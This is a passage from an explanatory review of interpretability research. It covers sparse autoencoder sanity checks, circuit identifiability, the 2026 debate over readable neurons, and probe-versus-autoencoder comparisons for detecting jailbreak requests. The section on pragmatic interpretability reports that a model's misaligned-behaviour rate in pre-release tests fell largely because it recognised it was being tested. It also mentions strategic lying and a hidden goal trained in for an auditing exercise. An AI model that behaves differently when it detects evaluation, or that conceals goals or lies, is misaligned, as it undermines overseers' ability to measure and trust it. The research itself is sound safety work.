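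Both teams accept that the toy network has more than one valid description, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. Makelov and colleagues point out that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which route a patch uses. But the direction in the MLP layer is poorly supported as an account of how GPT-2 normally tracks the names. That account could be correct only if the layer carried two signals that usually cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely.

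### What random networks reveal

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds equally good explanations in random and trained networks is measuring something other than learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to test sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on both versions and had a language model describe a sample of latents. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the right tokens in a text were highlighted.

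In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the test was still informative. Random layers apparently preserve enough information about the tokens for an autoencoder to find latents that are easy to describe.

Latents in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. The gap between random and trained models was wider when the models were small, which fits the earlier finding that shuffling the weights of a one-layer transformer produced much poorer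 latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version froze the latents' directions at their random starting values, another let them move only a limited distance, and a third froze the encoder's weights. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept from individual latents (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72).

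The second version is less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. That allows a learned component of up to 0.6, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. All three versions also left part of the autoencoder free to adapt. The results are strong evidence against using these scores as proof that the directions are correct, but they don't show that training the directions achieves nothing.

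In a further experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. The activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. Four kinds of autoencoder were given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Recovery is difficult in this setting because so many features overlap heavily in 100 dimensions. But overlap alone does not explain the failures, since the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

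### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary depends on its random starting weights. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets these weights. They then matched each latent with one in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. The shared fraction was 42% for a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160m and 30% for one of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B.

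Adding more seeds increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160m, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another dictionary responded to something unrelated. Such a latent may describe a real pattern, but a researcher who used the other seed would have missed it. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than top-k ones, although the top-k design did best on the artificial data above. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of latents that matched across seeds.

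More training data helps, but how much a dictionary needs cannot be judged from ordinary scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents matched by a strict standard. After 50 million, 29% did. They also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge if, among other conditions, the training objective has a single best solution and training finds it. Nobody has shown that real activations meet these conditions.

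The disagreement may be less serious than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional spaces that do reappear across seeds. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same space with different axes. Claims about the space could then still hold, but a researcher who names one axis "deception" needs that axis to be stable too.

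### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. It uses networks small enough to list every possible circuit, including one that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

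Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of finding an explanation. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's output and then interprets its neurons. The team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. The circuits had about 536 such readings each on average, more than 45,000 in total.

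In the other approach, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its variables. XOR, for instance, can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, the researcher swaps in activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places in total.

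The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

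The practical disagreement is smaller than these totals suggest, because a working circuit and the same circuit with an unnecessary connection count as two explanations, as does the same algorithm in two locations. Still, some of the explanations propose different algorithms, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one. Transformers trained on language may be more constrained than tiny logic networks, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone has to demonstrate this.

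### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for correlations that appear by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers can make a similar mistake, which they can fix by correcting for chance. It also describes a deeper problem, which is that several explanations can fit equally well, and more data won't help researchers choose between them.

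The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, as statisticians treat a drug's effect. Researchers would specify three things in advance: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. If q is a question about the network, such as what it outputs when a neuron is set to zero, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

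where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations have the lowest error, researchers should report all of them.

A small example shows why the choice of tests matters. An input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output, as does one with only B or one with both. Preferring small circuits still leaves two candidates. But if X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

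*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a test against random networks. A researcher applies the same method to N randomised versions of the network and counts the number r that score at least as well as the original. The p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (N + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

When the test used 100 random versions of BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer of the trained model, but they didn't significantly beat probes on the random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the tokens and survives random processing, so the other layers may still contain it, but the probe gives no evidence that training added any. The test can also support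 a claim, as it did in the last layers of Pythia-160m, where probes recovered the locations of places significantly better than they did when the layers were random and only the embeddings were trained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that comparison with a random network is a weak test. Passing it shows that a finding depends on training, but not that the explanation is better than a rival explanation of the same trained network. The proposal also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Much of the field's early research was exploratory, and requiring a p-value for every report of an unusual neuron would have slowed it down for little benefit.

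### Predictions, answer keys and shared networks

The most direct way to test rival explanations is to find a case where they make different predictions. A description of a latent should predict its activations on new kinds of text, including text that should not activate it. A description of a circuit should predict the effects of interventions that researchers did not use to find the circuit. The description of a bracket-counting circuit in a sparse model passed such a test when it correctly predicted the model's errors on long lists. A prediction like this is unlikely to be correct by chance, but its success supports only the parts of the explanation that the prediction depended on.

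To test the methods themselves, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. They can write a program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and see whether a method recovers it. They still have to agree on what counts as part of the task, as the dispute over position signals in a compiled transformer showed. Compiled networks tend to be tidier than trained ones, so a method may pass this test and still fail on a trained network. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because the method has missed a mechanism known to be there.

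Biologists have learned a great deal from *model organisms*, the few species, such as the fruit fly, that many laboratories study. If interpretability researchers likewise concentrated on a few trained networks, they could check one another's explanations and gradually build a reliable account to test new methods against. The small networks that combine group elements have partly played this role, since later teams tested and revised the first explanation. However, methods may become too well suited to the chosen networks.

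Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions, with a protocol that combines them. There is a strong case for using several dimensions, because an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, the naive circuit for identifying indirect objects was more faithful than the full circuit but less complete. A common framework would make results easier to compare, but researchers would still need an experiment to distinguish between two explanations with equal scores.

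### When several explanations can be true

Philosophers of science have long held that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. Descriptions of a program's purpose and of its machine instructions are compatible. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Finding many explanations for a network might therefore not be a problem.

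This reply works when the explanations answer different questions, or when one can be translated into the other without changing any prediction. The Clock and Pizza networks can share an abstract algorithm and still differ in how they carry it out. Two dictionaries that use different axes for the same plane are also compatible, as long as nobody claims that one set of axes has a special role in the network.

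Two explanations are not views of the same mechanism if they predict different results for the same experiment. In a network where neurons A and B both copy the same signal, "A carries the signal" implies that removing A would stop the output, and "B carries the signal" implies that removing B would. Both are wrong, because the other neuron would take over. A developer who relied on either explanation to disable a dangerous behaviour would remove one neuron and leave the behaviour intact.

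Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts of this kind by holding the behaviour and the level of description fixed. They allow that someone with a practical goal may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts what they need to know. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to steer a model in familiar situations, but less reassuring when the explanation has to hold in untested situations, where explanations that agreed on all the earlier evidence may make different predictions.

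## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had given up on reading single neurons. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, had helped persuade them to give up. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

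### The car circuit again

The idea of superposition entered the field through one circuit in InceptionV1, found by Cammarata and Olah in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The two assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

Suppose neuron A responds to one breed of dog and neuron B to another. The two breeds rarely appear together, so the network could store "car" by making both neurons fire at once. To retrieve it, a later neuron could compute ReLU(A + B − 1), which would output 1 for a car and 0 for either breed alone. If all later components treat A and B only as evidence about dogs, storing "car" there serves no purpose. Cammarata now explains the original connections as ordinary generalization and composition.

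This is a good argument because it depends on what the network does with the activations, not only on what excites the neurons. It also removes the field's best-known example. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind, and knows of none in print. But few people have looked for one by hand since the field moved to dictionaries, and the toy models still prove that training can produce superposition.

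The other famous example is the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Olah and colleagues had doubted that the two shared a feature, because feature visualization produced whiskers and shiny car fronts separately. The neuron also responds to cat legs, so Cammarata's explanation would have to cover those too. Researchers could test it by showing the network drawn V shapes without any cat or car, as they did with curves.

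### InceptionV1's last layer

The Circuits team found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made them look even worse. He argues that design changes developers have since made to help deep layers learn also made those layers easier to read. When he trained a version with such changes, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

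He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combined unrelated things in single neurons when they ran out of neurons, the small ones should have had more arbitrary mixtures, so this result is evidence against superposition in these networks. But an image classifier has a fixed list of categories to learn, and a language model has to keep track of far more.

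The improved network shows that architecture can make neurons hard to read, but not what the original network's neurons were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons through training. He found that they had begun responding to additional subjects similar to the ones they already responded to.

### How a neuron acquires related jobs

Cammarata calls this growth *recursive generalization*. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata and his co-authors had suggested the idea in a 2021 paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, but he had not yet watched neurons grow during training.

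The explanation matters because superposition makes a neuron's contents nearly arbitrary. A network could combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one thing a neuron detects would barely help predict the others. Under recursive generalization, the neuron's history connects the things it detects.

However, a determined reader can connect almost any two subjects in a few steps. Bolukbasi and colleagues' readers usually found patterns even along random directions. A suitable control would be to mix the texts that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons and ask the same person or model to explain the mixture. If they found a plausible connection as often as for real neurons, their judgement that the things a neuron responds to are related would be weak evidence. Training records are better evidence, because they can show whether "diy" came between "iy" and "do it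 yourself".

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A ReLU neuron is never negative, but many recent language models use neurons that multiply two numbers:

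activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Both the gate and the "up" value are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With a gate of 4 and an up value of 2, the activation is about 7.9. Changing the up value to −2 makes it about −7.9. With a gate of −4 and an up value of 2, it is about −0.14. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

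Judging the poles separately is reasonable, since they have opposite effects on later layers. But a neuron that is positive on recipes and negative on tax law has two clean poles and two unrelated jobs, so the 90% is not the share of neurons with a single job. Even the share with two clean poles would be only 81% if the exceptions were randomly distributed among the poles.

The number of concepts attributed to a neuron also depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its highest activation is 10, everything above 5 concerns the Titanic, and the other voyages and engines fall between 2 and 5. A threshold of 5 gives one concept, while a threshold of 2 gives two or three related ones. A percentile threshold may give a different count because it depends on how often the neuron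 fires. Cammarata prefers to base the threshold on each neuron's own range of activation.

Labelling mistakes can also make neurons seem less interpretable than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron often fired when "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata examined small samples more carefully and puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, counting only strong activations. He regards any single score as a rough guide and included one partly because early readers wanted a number.

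### How much of the change comes from better tools

The 2023 figures were very different. The median neuron that Bricken and colleagues rated scored 0 on a scale that, by Cammarata's account, went up to 14. Bills and colleagues, in a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, could explain only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons.

Subtracting these figures from 90% would not measure progress, because the standard changed along with the models and the tools. Bills and colleagues required an explanation to account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. The Qwen audit tests whether a pole has one main function. A neuron could fail the first test and pass the second without anyone understanding it better.

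One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much a better tool can change whether a neuron seems readable. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, had published automated descriptions of what makes such neurons fire, and the description of this one does not mention the name John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. It adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

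Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 and scoring Qwen's neurons by the 2023 standard would be the cleanest way to separate the causes. A large improvement on GPT-2 would have to come from the tools. The InceptionV1 result already suggests that architecture accounts for some of the change.

### Removing the weak activations

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports experiments to support the essay. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This makes it more reasonable to judge a neuron mainly by its strong activations.

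Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with by far the largest causal effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- *Detection.* A language model that had read the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely mentions the Titanic. Telling the Titanic from other ships would be harder.
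- *Simulation.* The team ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- *Writing new text.* The descriptions allowed a model to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive because it is a successful prediction about new inputs. But it shows only that the description identifies something that strongly excites the neuron, not that it identifies everything that does.

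### How many neurons a model needs

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, the same kind of ablation covers 23 open models. The study measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In every family of dense models (those without experts), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

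| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even with a correct label for every neuron, a researcher would have to account for 286,000 active neurons at each token in the largest model.

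The method also makes Goodfire's model look sparser than it is. The model's layers contain a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the proportion kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, 12% must be kept.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each token to particular experts. A neuron that receives only similar tokens will look specialised. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

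A single task may need far fewer neurons. According to the same reply, Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. This result supports using neurons as the nodes of a circuit, but a faithful circuit can still contain neurons that nobody can label.

### How other researchers responded

Some readers were delighted, and one called the essay a major moment in scientific history. According to *Media Monitor*, the specialists quoted by MIT Technology Review were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a top model's workings are understood, and objected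 that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Potts responded before Goodfire published its measurements. Given those measurements, "hunch" is too harsh a word for the claim that strong activations are readable. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because labelling a part is much easier than explaining how hundreds of thousands of parts produce an answer. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

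Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models near their capacity. Compression is much more necessary in the stream, and she argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer working MLP subcomponents than MLP neurons, though this evidence comes from one small model. Her position would explain how neurons could be readable in a model that still stores more features than its stream has dimensions.

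Readable neurons would also leave a problem that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) described in August in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They hold the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but their argument about connections applies even to perfectly readable parts. Two neurons that share the residual stream, like two latents of a cross-layer transcoder, can have a large weight between them and never interact on real text. Turner and colleagues call such connections *interference weights* when they are useless or harmful to the model. A researcher with a correct label for every neuron could therefore still mistake a connection that does nothing for part of a mechanism.

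### Does a readable label make the neuron the unit?

Cammarata concludes that neurons are the network's building blocks because they are readable, but they could be readable without being the building blocks. For example, each of InceptionV1's ten curve detectors has an accurate label, yet the natural unit may be the whole group. In the modular addition network, most neurons follow a simple wave, but the network represents a number's angle with two directions that many neurons share.

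Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the individual neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that random networks can also yield plausible explanations. A circuit can mislead even in a network trained to be readable. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiments of Gao and colleagues on three language tasks and gives four lines of evidence that their pruning method produces circuits that do not match what the model does.

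A fairer test is to compare neurons with another way of dividing the same network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the principal components of its activations. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the architectural improvements he considers important, so the comparison needs repeating on a modern model.

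Neurons have had mixed results in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The classifiers may have done better because the relevant information is spread over many neurons, but they were also trained on labelled examples.

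### Experiments that would separate the two views

Cammarata's view and superposition predict different results for several experiments:

| Experiment | If neurons are the units | If neurons hold features in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model from new random weights | Things that share a neuron are related every time | Unrelated things share neurons, and the combinations change |
| Remove one neuron's strong activations | The damage mostly stays within the subject of its label | The damage reaches unrelated subjects |
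| Find later components that read several neurons together | The neurons' labels predict the response | The components respond to things that no label mentions |
| Train smaller models | Neurons cover broader categories | Neurons mix more unrelated things |

Cammarata has done the last of these with image classifiers, and the result supported his view. The third is the most direct because it repeats his check of the car circuit on circuits that nobody chose in advance.

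Tigges and colleagues' simulations measure how well a description repairs the loss of a single neuron. A more demanding test would replace many neurons at once with values predicted from their labels. Nanda and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a modular addition network, which kept working when they replaced most of its neurons with formulas. If the labels capture what matters, a language model should also keep working when a whole layer runs on predicted values. If it fails even though each neuron passes when tested alone, the labels are missing information that the neurons carry together.

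The choice of text could change the result of any of these tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire, asks which prompts and documents the team used. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Tigges and colleagues' detection test does not make that comparison. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai was preparing a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

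## Whether full understanding is the right goal

Two sets of experiments comparing sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods started an argument in early 2025 over whether researchers should try to explain a network completely. The argument mixes three questions: whether anyone can fully reverse-engineer a large model, whether they could do it soon enough to matter, and whether AI safety requires it.

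### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported a test of whether autoencoders were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would eventually support ambitious goals, it should already do something that simpler methods could not. They chose to test it on detecting harmful requests, including those with a *jailbreak*, text meant to get around a model's safety training.

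Because autoencoders learn without labels, the team did not expect them to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but it did expect an advantage on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe uses every dimension of an activation, so it might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few latents seemed more likely to rely on the relevant concepts.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests had jailbreaks, and others had a twist that made them harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and twists that were absent from the training data. The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

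The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single latent could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it did well on similar prompts but worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The problem was partly that the dictionaries lost information. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activation. Smith and colleagues also considered that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have performed poorly.

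The latents did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the probes, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simple methods, and they found no consistent advantage for probes built from latents.

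### Steering toward 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. One of the simplest methods was the *difference in means*, which needs only examples with and without the concept:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

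The dot product of w with an activation detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model.

For steering, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The benchmark combines these scores with a harmonic mean, which punishes any weak point. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any point makes the result zero. These are some of the averages:

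| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting is a hard baseline for steering to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But the difference in means also beat the latents on both tasks, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train an autoencoder.

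The detection results reflect the labels as much as the latents. A language model had written the published labels, and when the team used labelled examples to choose a latent instead, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Even that was barely better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that counts the words in the text without using the model. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, which is another sign that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe detects.

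Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels can help with steering too. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and looked for latents whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts. They kept the 50 best matches after filtering. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

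Jørgensen and Hansen's result corrects the claim that latents steer badly in general. But they kept only the latents that had a good match, whereas AxBench sampled from the published list, so their result doesn't show that someone who needs a particular concept will find a good latent for it.

### Simple methods first

After its experiments, the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing research on autoencoders but kept them for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change, from complete reverse engineering to whatever work with model internals best prepares for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

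Under this approach, researchers begin with a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They choose a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that would show progress toward the goal. They first try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a more complicated method only if these fail. Researchers can also follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that would check what they found.

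The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not produce a better one.

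The DeepMind team also regretted how it had measured progress. For much of 2024, it had judged autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and it learned little from those scores about what the autoencoders were good for. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but still miss a model that lies strategically.

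*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this way of judging research selects for methods that beat the baseline, whether or not they produce understanding. Interpretability methods have extra overhead, and they would have to outperform methods that ignore the model's internals. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

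The framework can accommodate some of this criticism, because a proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to find it. The time limit is harder to defend. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve detectors, and in 2020 nobody could have named a safety task that their work would help with.

### The argument from complexity

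Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had called for a larger retreat in the AI Frontiers article in May 2025. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour emerges from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the next.

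Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record. They call the returns on more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive less money and effort. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does one task, and found a group of components that seemed responsible. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

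That claim is too strong. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method for looking inside image networks. But these successes made models more capable, so they don't answer the complaint about safety.

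The comparison with the weather is imperfect because meteorologists already know which large-scale quantities to follow, such as pressure and temperature, while nobody has a similar list for a language model. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability has been an attempt to find one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. The evidence for it is mixed. AxBench tested linear artificial tomography, a method from the paper that introduced representation engineering. The method scored 0.712 for detection, slightly above the latents with published labels, and 0.127 for steering, slightly below them. The difference in means, which also uses whole patterns of activity, did better on both. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was a more useful success for this approach because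 it dealt with a real problem in a commercial model.

### Leo Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

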